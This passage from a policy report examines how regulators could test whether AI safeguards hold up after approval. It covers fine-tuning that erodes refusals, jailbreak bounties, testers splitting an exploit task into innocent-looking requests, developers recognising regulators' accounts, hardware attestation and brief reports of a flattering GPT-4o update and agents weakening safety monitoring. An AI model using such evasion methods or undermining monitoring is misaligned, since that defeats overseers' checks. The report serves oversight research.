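| Several probes, updated continuously | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| One probe, retrained from scratch at each step | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Several probes, retrained from scratch at each step | 0.26 | 0.88 |

With only 40 prompts, the difference between 0.09 and 0.11 means little, so a regulator would have rated the first two probe-trained models as about equal to Llama. It might even have preferred the model with several continuously updated probes, which had scored 0.07 on one type of jailbreak, compared with 0.59 for Llama. The gap of 0.7 after harmless training is far too large to be explained by the choice of prompts.

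The researchers suggest that their safety training made only a small change to the weights, which further training easily overrode, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, a regulator should ask how a developer added a safeguard as well as how well it scores.

The experiment does not show that Llama's safeguards are durable in general. When at least a fifth of the 400 conversations were harmful, every model, including Llama, scored between 0.66 and 0.87. Even harmless data can do more damage than this experiment suggests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Llama model on harmless data but searched through 40 training configurations for the most damaging result, and the model's average score reached 0.35. They used different prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, the closely related Llama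 3.1 8B went from helping with under 1 percent of harmful requests to between 34 and 59 percent after training on general or coding instructions. Fine-tuning on a single harmless data set is therefore probably an easy test of whether a model's safeguards are durable.

### Fine-tuned models that people share

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, whereas laboratory experiments use data that researchers chose. They started with about 2,700 models derived from four popular small models, filtered them by keyword, and had an AI judge score how well each was documented. They then picked a varied set by hand from the best-documented models. The main results cover eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B.

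The Llama group's average safety score was 4.9 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the original safety-trained model's. The Qwen group's average did not fall, but individual models varied widely, with one Qwen model losing 13 points and another gaining 18.

The Llama average also depends heavily on two of the eight models, which account for about four-fifths of the net loss. One of them is the version of Llama from before its instruction training, so its lower score doesn't reflect safeguards lost to fine-tuning. Without these two, the average loss is just over 1 point. The sample also included some deliberately unsafe models, yet one whose maker had removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points. The original Llama model scored just 56 out of 100, so there may not have been much safety to lose. These results are good evidence that the effect of fine-tuning varies widely in practice, but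 regulators can't use them to estimate how much a typical fine-tuned model loses.

Han and Takahashi also tested a repair that needs no further training. They derived a small correction from the original safety-trained model and added it to the weights of each fine-tuned version. The Llama group's safety score rose by 8.5 points, to above that of the original model. The group also recovered about 55 percent of its loss on a combined score that includes cyber misuse, needless refusals and general ability, but three of the eight models got worse on that score. In versions of a much larger Qwen model, with 27 billion weights, safety rose by 5.6 points but the score for accepting harmless requests fell by 7.6.

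The size of these gains is uncertain because the three AI judges all agreed on only 22 percent of answers, and some of the safety gains could become losses if only one judge's ratings were used. The repair is still promising because a company could apply it cheaply without knowing the model's training history. But the repaired model needs its own test because the repair is itself a modification.

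### Deliberate removal and the safeguards that resist it

Safeguards do much worse against people who want to remove them. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. For every model, at least one kind raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge. Five of the models had defenses that their makers had added to prevent tampering.

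One of these defenses lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but made no difference against deliberate attacks. Another reduced the worst result by 0.12, but the model lost more than half its score on the knowledge test. A developer that promises "tamper-resistant" safeguards should therefore have to specify whether they resist accidents, deliberate attacks or both, and how much they reduce the model's usefulness.

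A regulator should also be wary of developers' own durability tests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), researchers who propose defenses often report that their defenses withstand thousands of harmful training examples or more, but the best last only several hundred training steps when other teams try to break them. The researchers who propose defenses may be testing weaker attacks than a determined outsider would try.

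The strongest positive result comes from removing dangerous material before a model learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch after filtering out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, over ten times as many as the best existing defenses withstood. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities, and the filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

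Filtering works because a refusal only stops a model from using what it knows, while a filtered model has to learn the subject first. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and none of the defenses in the study resisted fine-tuning combined with such information.

Casper and colleagues note that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies, such as a model's willingness to answer harmful requests. It is unclear whether filtering would work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. This is a serious limitation for approvals like Fable 5's, where the government was concerned about hacking. A developer also has to filter before the main training run, so a regulator can't ask for filtering as a last-minute condition.

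### Fine-tuning services run by developers

Customers can fine-tune some hosted models without having the weights. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that offer this. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains and hosts a new version of the model. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) points out that the developer doesn't repeat its expensive safety training and so implicitly assumes that the model's refusals will survive fine-tuning.

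Unlike a publisher of weights, the developer can inspect the customer's data, test the fine-tuned model before anyone uses it, and keep its safety classifiers running around the model. But inspecting the data isn't enough. As *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) explains, a filter for harmful examples doesn't catch harmless data that happens to weaken refusals, and the resulting model may do its intended task so well that nobody suspects a problem.

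Egler (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested a more thorough check. An AI agent examined the customer's data and the model before and after training, then gave the job a risk score. In over 1,400 audits, the best setup caught 56 percent of malicious jobs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless ones, which makes it useful only as one layer of protection. The false alarm rate is less certain than the number of audits suggests, because the audits of harmless jobs covered only five models and real customers' jobs vary far more. Subtle, unintended damage from harmless data remained hard to catch.

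Other researchers try to strengthen the model before customers train it. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports a defense that held through 50 passes over a mixture of harmless and harmful data, while some earlier methods failed after five. Hossain and colleagues found that another defense, with carefully chosen settings, cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 in a short attack where only 2 percent of the data was harmful, but failed against a stronger attack. The weaker attack is still realistic for a fine-tuning service, since a few harmful examples could slip past the developer's filter. These defenses could be worth requiring for such services, though they would do little for a model whose weights are public.

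### The developer's own updates

The fine-tuning experiments are less informative about a developer's own updates. A developer can repeat its safety training after other changes and test the result before release, so it may avoid much of the damage that customers cause by accident, though it can still get an update wrong.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Casper and colleagues write that outside evaluation after the release found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI couldn't have reversed a release of its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in this way, because users keep the copies they download. A test that only checked whether GPT-4o refused dangerous requests could have missed the problem, since a model can flatter users and still refuse to help them build a weapon. A test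 after an update should therefore cover every behavior that the approval depends on.

### From small open models to large hosted ones

Most of these experiments used models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, because researchers can download and train them cheaply. The models a government is most likely to restrict are probably hosted and much larger.

The limited evidence on model size is mixed. In the Qwen3 family, Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on general and coding instructions raised harmful compliance by 20 to 31 points in the 8-billion-weight model, but by 11 to 20 points in the 32-billion-weight model. Larger size showed no such benefit against deliberate attacks. Hossain and colleagues got a score of 0.93 from a 70-billion-weight Llama model, compared with 0.83 from its smaller relative. Size might offer some protection against accidental weakening of safeguards, but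 a regulator shouldn't count on it against deliberate attacks.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards on models that the developer hosts. Casper and colleagues note that several studies demonstrated this through developers' own fine-tuning services, and *GradShield* (2026) describes the erosion as affecting both open and closed models. The erosion can matter less on a hosted model, because a classifier can still block dangerous answers as long as the developer hasn't switched it off for fine-tuned versions.

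The experiments justify testing whether fine-tuning weakens a large hosted model's safeguards, but they aren't strong enough evidence to predict whether it will, or by how much. Cao and colleagues tested only English data and one general type of training, and their conclusions about behavior don't cover models that reason before answering, as many leading models do.

### Testing durability before approval

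An open-weight model needs a durability test before approval more than any other, because nobody can recall it once it is released. The test should cover both harmless fine-tuning and deliberate attacks by people outside the company. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release. Refusals have done badly in such tests, so the regulator should base its decision mainly on what the model could do if it refused nothing.

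A hosted model needs a durability test if customers can fine-tune it. If they can't, the regulator would probably learn more by testing each of the developer's updates. The regulator would also learn little from a durability test about the risk from stolen weights, since a thief could remove the refusals anyway.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, wants to let customers fine-tune Heron. The regulator could choose six harmless data sets that resemble customers' work and have Larkfield train three versions on each. It would then send the same 500 harmful requests to Heron and to all 18 versions, with the classifier off so that it doesn't hide any loss of Heron's own safeguards. If Heron helps with 10 requests, 17 of the versions help with about 12 each, and one helps with 90, the 18 versions average about 16, or 3 percent. The regulator should judge the service by its worst results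 as well as this low average, because a customer could receive a version like the one that helps with 90.

Repeated runs also make rare failures easier to find. If one run in ten badly weakens the model's safeguards and the runs are independent, three runs have a 27 percent chance of including a failure, while 18 have an 85 percent chance.

*GradShield* warns that small choices in how testers measure safety can change the result considerably, so the regulator should set the prompts, the judge and the scoring rules in advance. It should also test the original and modified models together, so that it doesn't mistake a change of judge for a change in the model.

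### When a modified model needs a new test

The number of training examples is a poor way to decide which changes are small enough for an approval to exempt. Among runs that ended with weaker refusals, Cao and colleagues found that the median rise in harmful compliance was already 9 points after 200 examples, an eighth of the training, and reached 22 points by the end. Even proof that the weights had changed only slightly wouldn't show that the model still refused harmful requests.

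A better rule would require a short test after every change to the weights and reserve the expensive tests for cases that look risky.

| Change | Test before anyone uses the new version |
|---|---|
| Any change to the weights, by the developer or a customer | Short fixed test with harmful and harmless requests |
| Short test shows a loss beyond an agreed margin | Full test, including skilled testers looking for jailbreaks |
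| Training on a restricted subject, or a change to the safety training | Full test |
| Repair of a weakened version | Short test again, with attention to needless refusals |
| New classifier settings or instructions, same weights | No durability test, but a new check of configuration and effectiveness |

A fine-tuning service could produce thousands of versions of a model, far more than a regulator could test. The developer would have to run the short test automatically on each version and keep the results, and the regulator could repeat the test on a random sample. If customers hold the weights, the approval would have to make them responsible for running the test, subject to any duties the law places on people who modify models.

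Probes could make this screening take less compute. Cao and colleagues found that a probe trained on the original model could rank its fine-tuned versions fairly well by how much their refusals had weakened, without generating any answers. The readings didn't carry over from one model to another, so each approved model would need its own calibration. A developer could use such a probe to identify the versions that most need a full test, but versions with good readings should still get the short test.

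## Repeated testing of safeguards on models in public use

A hosted model's safeguards can change after approval even if no customer fine-tunes or attacks it. Customers dislike having harmless requests blocked, which gives the developer a commercial reason to loosen its classifiers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, users of one company that routes requests among AI models wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such blocks. The developer also replaces its models every few months and adds products that give customers new ways to access them. Some changes are accidental. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its own AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring while following routine instructions.

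### What Anthropic changed after July 1

Anthropic announced on launch day that it would loosen Fable 5's safeguards. It wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned them conservatively and was working to reduce false positives, which are harmless requests blocked by mistake. The classifier it added to satisfy the government instead increased false positives on coding and debugging requests. The three later changes in the table all reduced the number of blocks.

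| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect, by Anthropic's figures |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with the new cyber classifier | More harmless requests blocked (no figure given) |
| August 6–7 | New biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology requests sent to a weaker model |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks per session in Claude Code, its programming tool |
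| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Fable 5 originally blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. The company then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and professional research. The product kept the name Fable 5, so the name did not show that the classifier had changed.

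The change also reached customers at different times. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives August 6 as the update's date on the company's own products, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms "to follow". A regulator who tested only Anthropic's website that week would have learned little about what cloud customers were getting.

The September change altered what the cyber safeguards were supposed to block. In July, Anthropic had said that Fable 5 should not find vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, anyone may now use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code. The classifiers still block requests to find vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have than source code, and requests to write exploits.

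The company's tests give some support for letting the public use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws but not to write exploits. With safeguards off, the model behind Fable 5.1 found flaws in 78.7 percent of trials on one set of open-source programs, compared with 79.4 percent for the less restricted Claude Opus 5. But it built the most serious kind of exploit for 17 targets, while Opus 5 did so for only four. This suggests that letting people find flaws with Fable 5.1 added little to what Opus 5 already offered, but letting them write exploits would have added much more.

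The new policy makes the June test results hard to use as a baseline. Amazon's researchers had alarmed officials by getting Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities, which Fable 5.1 is allowed to do. If a regulator repeated the test behind the original claim of over 99 percent, the block rate might fall sharply even though no safeguard had failed. Even with a dated copy of the old policy, the regulator would have to decide whether the approval allowed the developer to change that policy.

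New products have also widened access. Under Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, only vetted users can use Mythos 5.1 directly, but the company also built the model into Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs. Any business with a Claude Enterprise subscription can use Claude Security. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Security also offers Mythos 5.2, including to customers outside the vetting program. An inspector who compared Anthropic's accounts with a list of vetted organizations would miss these users. The risk is probably smaller because they can't ask the model for whatever they like, but a condition limiting who may use a model should specify whether it covers such products.

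Anthropic is also moving some monitoring records to its customers. Under a system it began introducing in the fall, business customers store the data used to detect misuse on their own cloud infrastructure, and by default they do any human review themselves. A regulator who wanted those records would have to ask the customers as well as Anthropic.

### Fewer blocks and weaker safeguards

If the two reductions in cyber blocks multiply, Fable 5.2 blocks about 16 percent as many cyber requests as Fable 5 did. This figure is rough because Anthropic measured the first reduction in Claude Code and the second across three products. It also doesn't show that the safeguards got weaker. Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful. A new one that blocked 400 might stop all 20 harmful requests or only ten.

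Someone has to send harmful requests to find out which has happened. Anthropic did this for Fable 5.1, and its classifiers flagged essentially all the harmful examples in the company's own set. The company also ran an automated attacker, a language model without safeguards that had 400 calls to get Fable 5.1 to complete a task such as building ransomware. The attacker learned when a request was blocked and could try another approach. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5. The comparison is fair because Anthropic, which had changed some of the tasks since its earlier reports, reran both models on the revised set.

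Pogorelec reports that Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before. That may well be true, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, and a regulator would want the test results by category of request.

### Whether any government tested again

No regulator is publicly known to have re-tested Fable's safeguards since July 1. The US government and the UK AI Security Institute were among those who tested Fable for Anthropic before the June launch. Anthropic's posts on the August and September changes mention outside experts and private testing firms, but no government test of the new safeguards. The US government is listed as a partner in the program that gives vetted biologists access to Mythos 5.1. The UK institute also tested Mythos 5.2, but *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists that work under alignment, which concerns the model's own behavior, and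 Mythos has looser safeguards than Fable.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, may have run tests without announcing them. Anthropic's June promise to give officials early access probably covers Fable 5.1, because the company called that model one of the world's most advanced.

The August biology update seems to fall outside that promise because it involved no new model. Anthropic also promised to share safeguards that it builds in response to jailbreaks or misuse, but it made this update because users complained about blocked questions. The June promises therefore cover repairs to safeguards better than loosening of them. A duty to give notice of every classifier change, whatever the reason, would cover both.

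### Detecting a change from outside

Without such notice, a regulator has to infer changes from the model's answers. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou measured such changes by sending the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, GPT-4 answered 21 percent in March and 5 percent in June, while GPT-3.5 rose from 2 to 8 percent. The fall for GPT-4 is too large to be chance, but the rise for GPT-3.5 could be. The researchers knew they were comparing two versions, so they did not have to detect that the model had changed.

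In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin present a statistical test for judging whether a hosted model is the same as a trusted copy. The test compares several answers from each to the same prompts. With an average of ten answers per prompt, it had a median detection rate of 77 percent across a range of alterations, such as compressing the weights or fine-tuning. When the researchers applied it to companies hosting Meta's Llama models, 11 of 31 services gave answers that differed detectably from those of the original weights. A regulator of a closed model has no trusted copy, so it would have to collect reference answers on the day of approval.

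A cheaper method uses the probabilities that some services report for each word or word fragment. Timothée Chauvin and colleagues (2025) found that they could detect a single step of fine-tuning by requesting one fragment of output at a time and averaging these probabilities, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The method does not work if the developer does not report probabilities, and it also flags harmless changes.

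These methods mainly detect changes to the model, and a regulator who used ordinary prompts could easily miss a change to the classifier around it. A looser classifier would still allow a request for a recipe and block one for ransomware, but it would block fewer borderline requests. For example, a regulator might choose 100 borderline requests, of which the classifier blocked 50 at approval. If the developer then cut such blocks by 60 percent, the classifier would block only about 20. A monthly test of this kind costs little and would have caught changes as large as Anthropic's. The regulator could then use clearly harmful requests to find out whether the change matters.

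Each test request needs a new conversation, because once Fable hands a flagged request to an Opus model, the rest of the conversation stays on Opus. The classifiers also read stored memories and attached files, so any left over from one test could affect the next. Developers who connect to the model directly receive a refusal with a coded reason unless they set up the automatic switch to Opus.

Outside testing is much weaker if the developer hides its interventions, as Anthropic planned to do for some AI development requests before it dropped the idea. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the original plan, which included altering the user's prompt as one proposed method. Anthropic expected the hidden interventions to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, so a random sample of 1,000 requests would have had about a 26 percent chance of including an affected one.

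### Bounties and public competitions

A regulator can also learn from people who try to break safeguards for money or prestige. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude with classifiers meant to block questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with it. Four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes.

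In an earlier invitation-only program, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic revised the classifiers to refuse far fewer before the second program. The two programs also had different participants and rules, so the revision may not explain why the second one found a universal jailbreak. Still, the results are a good reason to repeat a bounty after each major change instead of relying on the result for an older version.

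The largest public competition of that spring tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents and succeeded over 60,000 times (about 3 percent). Yet for most of the forbidden behaviors, attackers could get nearly every agent to misbehave within 10 to 100 attempts.

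After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks. The company's account of its safeguard tests for Fable 5.1 includes no results from the program. The number of reports alone would be hard to interpret, because a low number might mean that the safeguards were strong or that few people had tried to break them. A regulator should ask for the number of active participants, the hours they spent, the rewards offered and the time taken to fix each confirmed jailbreak. The regulator should also have direct access to the submissions, since a developer decides which ones count.

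### How many blocked attempts are enough

Suppose a regulator wants to show that fewer than 1 percent of attempts get past a safeguard. If the true success rate were 1 percent, the chance that *n* independent attempts would all fail is 0.99^*n*, which drops below 5 percent at 299 attempts. So if the safeguard blocks 299 attempts in a row, the regulator can say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is under 1 percent. To show that it is under 0.1 percent, the regulator would need 2,995 blocked attempts in a row.

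A safeguard can easily fail this test and still be good enough. If 0.5 percent of attempts succeed, which is well within the limit, the chance of 299 blocks in a row is only about 22 percent. The regulator could instead plan a test of 473 attempts and allow one success, which gives the same confidence, but it has to choose between the two tests before it starts. If it sees one success in the first 299 attempts and only then decides to continue, it gives the safeguard an extra chance to pass.

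Some of the private tests of Fable 5.1 were too small to support a strong claim. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker to try to get answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve good or bad purposes. The attacker got useful information on none of the harmful questions and two of the others. If the questions were a random sample of their kind, its true success rate could be as high as 3 percent for harmful questions and from about 0.2 to 7 percent for the others.

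The attempts must also be independent. Sending one jailbreak 299 times with small changes in wording is closer to a single test than to 299.

### Testing every week

Repeating a test also makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a regulator runs a weekly test on Heron, the invented model whose classifier must block at least 95 percent of a set of cyberattack requests, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93 percent. Two or three times a year, the regulator would wrongly accuse Larkfield, Heron's developer, of breaking its promise, and both would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

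The simplest way to limit false alarms is to require stronger evidence each week. If each weekly test has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is about 5 percent. However, the stricter test takes longer to detect a real decline. With 200 requests a week, the regulator would raise the alarm at 22 failures instead of 16. If the true block rate fell to 90 percent, the chance of catching the decline in any one week would be about 35 percent instead of about 86 percent. Over four weeks, the stricter test would still catch it about 82 percent of the time. That delay may be acceptable when safeguards weaken slowly for commercial reasons, but not when there is a dangerous jailbreak.

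Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, propose a method that lets an auditor look at the results after every request and stop at any time. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and makes a series of bets against the claim that the system meets its target. The odds are set so that, if the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks. An auditor who reaches $20 can therefore reject the claim with a false-alarm risk of at most 5 percent for the entire audit.

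In the simplest version, each result multiplies the auditor's money by the probability of that result at a specific worse rate, divided by its probability at the target rate. For Heron, the target is 95 percent blocked, and the worse rate might be 90 percent. Each blocked request then multiplies the money by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, and each failure multiplies it by 0.10/0.05, or 2. A week with 20 failures in 200 requests would turn $1 into about $62, enough for an alarm. A week with ten failures in 200, exactly the target rate, would leave about four cents.

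Those losses make the simplest version slow to detect a later drop in the block rate. After ten weeks with the rate on target, the auditor would have almost nothing left, and if the rate then fell to 90 percent, it would take about nine weeks to win enough back. Zhou and colleagues also offer versions designed to detect a change partway through. A regulator could do something similar by dividing its dollar into 52 equal stakes and starting to bet with a new one each week. The stake first bet when the rate fell would raise the alarm in about two weeks, and the risk of a false alarm during the year would still be at most 5 percent.

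The method also lets testers choose their next prompts based on earlier results, as skilled testers already do. In the researchers' experiments, 20 observations were sometimes enough to reach a conclusion.

A pass is weaker evidence than an alarm. Zhou and colleagues test for a pass separately, by betting against the claim that the auditor's search will eventually find a failure. Winning that bet shows only that this particular search did not work. They prove that a pass would show the whole system to be robust if the auditor's method were certain to find any failure in the long run, and they warn against claiming robustness when the auditor is weak. Their definition of a failure also covers only groups of inputs above a chosen minimum share of the total, and a single strange prompt that gets past a model's safeguards could be far below any practical minimum.

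### Attackers who adapt

All of these calculations treat attempts as random draws, but real attackers reuse and share methods that work, and they try again after each repair. A safeguard that blocked 299 attempts in a row might later fail completely against a method that none of those attempts used.

Testers at Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1, trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities. They never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, however, they split the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without telling the model what the requests were for. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit after a weaker AI model supplied the missing steps.

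Anthropic argues that weaker models could probably have produced similar results without Fable 5.1's help. This is plausible for well-known vulnerabilities, but the company reports no test of it. Counting blocked requests would have missed the problem, because the policy allowed every request the testers used. A regulator should therefore measure whether skilled people who are free to use other models and several accounts can complete a harmful task, and how long it takes them. If the time falls from two weeks to two days between tests, that is a useful warning even if the block rate hasn't changed.

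### Could the developer recognize the tests?

Unannounced tests lose their value if the developer can recognize them. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during the tests. A developer could similarly apply a stricter classifier to accounts it believed belonged to a regulator. There is no evidence that any AI developer has done this, but it would be technically easy.

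Developers could easily spot a careless regulator's accounts. The accounts might be new, share a payment method or network address, send the same 200 requests every Monday, and never ask for anything else. Developers already look for linked accounts to catch companies that copy their models' answers, so they might identify the regulator's accounts without meaning to. They might also suspend the accounts for sending too many harmful requests, which would end the test.

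The regulator could open accounts at different times, buy access through several cloud companies, reword its requests and mix them with ordinary work. It should test both old and new accounts, because developers sometimes treat them differently. Since September 1, for example, Anthropic has blocked a known copying technique on newly created developer accounts but not yet on existing ones. The regulator could also pay ordinary customers to send some requests from accounts with a long history of normal use. The approval would have to allow this, because the requests might otherwise breach the developer's terms and cause the customers to lose their accounts.

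The regulator can check directly for special treatment by sending the same requests from accounts the developer knows about and from accounts it doesn't. If the developer blocked 98 percent of 1,000 requests from the known accounts and 94 percent of 1,000 from the hidden ones, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 requests from each group, the same gap could easily be due to chance. Before accusing anyone of cheating, the regulator should also rule out innocent causes, such as a cloud platform that hasn't yet received an update.

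## Technical proof that the approved model is the one running

Test requests show how a model behaves, but they can't prove which model is answering. Larkfield, the invented developer, could replace Heron with a cheaper model that blocks the same requests, and the regulator might never detect the switch through its test accounts. Cryptography and security features built into chips can give more direct evidence of which model is running.

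### A fingerprint of the approved weights

The simplest tool is a commitment, a short string much like the hash of Heron's weights that the regulator could record at approval. A commitment is binding, meaning the developer can't find other weights that produce the same string. It should also be hiding, meaning nobody can work out the weights from the string. Hashing the weights together with a secret random number produces a commitment with both properties.

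A mismatch doesn't show what kind of change was made. If Larkfield changes a single weight from 0.1250 to 0.1251, the new hash will look as unrelated to the old one as if Larkfield had retrained the model to help with cyberattacks. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, point out that a hash takes only 32 bytes but can't distinguish a limited adjustment from an arbitrary one. Compressing the weights to save memory also causes a mismatch.

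A commitment to the weights can also match when something important has changed. Anthropic's August update to Fable 5 replaced a classifier without introducing a new model, so a fingerprint of the model's weights would presumably have stayed the same. A better commitment would also cover the classifier's weights, its threshold and the model's standing instructions. If the developer hashes each file separately and then hashes the list of hashes, an inspector can see which file changed.

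### Hardware attestation

A commitment has to be linked to the computers that serve customers. One way is to run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how this works with Intel processors and Nvidia's AI chips:

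1. When the protected area starts, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a hash of the software it has loaded.
2. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that certificates trace back to the manufacturer.
3. The AI chip supplies its own signed report.
4. The verifier checks the signatures and the measurements. The AI chip releases the keys for the encrypted session only if everything is valid.

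This process is called remote attestation. The verifier compares the measurements with a reference, which *EnclaveX* (2026) calls a "golden measurement". The regulator would record this reference when approving the model.

The measurement covers the software, so the weights need a separate check. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup, and the chip signs the hash. A regulator could compare that hash with the developer's commitment. But someone must also inspect the measured software to confirm that it can't load different weights later.

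Attestation alone doesn't rule out a trick like the alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case, since Larkfield could attest one server and serve customers from another. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) solves this by including a hash of the request and the reply in each signed statement. A regulator with ordinary accounts could then ask for a statement with every reply and check that the approved software produced that reply.

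The protection itself slows the model only slightly. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion weights on a machine with Nvidia B200 chips, with protection on and off. Protection reduced the text the model could process per second by about 1.5 percent on four chips and 3 percent on eight, though poor software settings raised the loss to between 30 and 40 percent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also reports small losses: under 7 percent for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

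These results update *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which reported in April that protected AI chips couldn't yet work together on one job. However, Asad and Grunseid tested only one machine, and a leading model may need several. They also assumed the protected area was secure and measured only its overhead.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says that strong attestation evidence requires a sound implementation, an up-to-date reference, and a trustworthy attestation system from the manufacturer. Attackers may also extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing. This matters more when the developer under inspection owns the chips, because it can take them apart. A regulator might prefer attestation from a cloud company's machines, since the developer would need that company's help to tamper with them.

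### Classifiers and account rules

Attestation can cover a classifier as well as the model. Jin and colleagues put a safety filter and its settings inside a measured program that handles all of an AI agent's inputs and outputs, while the agent stays private. If the developer edits the filter's code or settings, the measurement changes. For Heron, this would expose the small threshold changes that Larkfield might otherwise make whenever customers complained.

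The researchers tested the system by tampering with it. Users' checks detected all ten changes to the filter's code, all 100 changes to the signed statement and all 100 changes to the reply. Running inside the protected area made replies and filtering 25 to 38 percent slower, and each signed statement took another tenth of a second. The rented machine cost about 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent. That ratio compares two small machines without AI chips and would matter little to a company that runs a large model.

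The experiment had an important gap because the protected program sent its requests to outside services that ran both the agent's model and one of the filters, Llama Guard 3. A signed statement proved that the program had called the filter, but not which weights the service had used. For a real approval, the filter would have to run inside a protected area too.

Jin and colleagues also warn against treating proof that a filter ran as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 percent of unsafe content. A developer can also look for jailbreaks against its own filter, and the design makes this easier by requiring the filter's code to be public. The code could stay private if a regulator inspected it and kept the reference measurement.

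Rules about what an AI agent may do can be attested in a similar way. *KNOX* (2026) describes a way to sign the rules together with the request and the regulations the rules came from, so that nobody can later substitute more permissive rules. The same approach could prove that a program checked each account against the list of 40 organizations approved to use Heron's restricted version. It couldn't prove that a hospital employee, rather than someone with a borrowed password, was using the hospital's account.

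### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without seeing the secret information behind it. Here the developer proves that the committed weights produced a given reply to a given request. The regulator has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not the developer's hardware.

Such proofs are possible because checking arithmetic can be much easier than doing it. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers gives a third. An inspector can multiply both sides by the same random list of numbers and compare the results, which takes far less work than repeating the calculation. If the claimed table is wrong, the results will almost certainly differ. Much of a language model's computation is multiplying tables like these.

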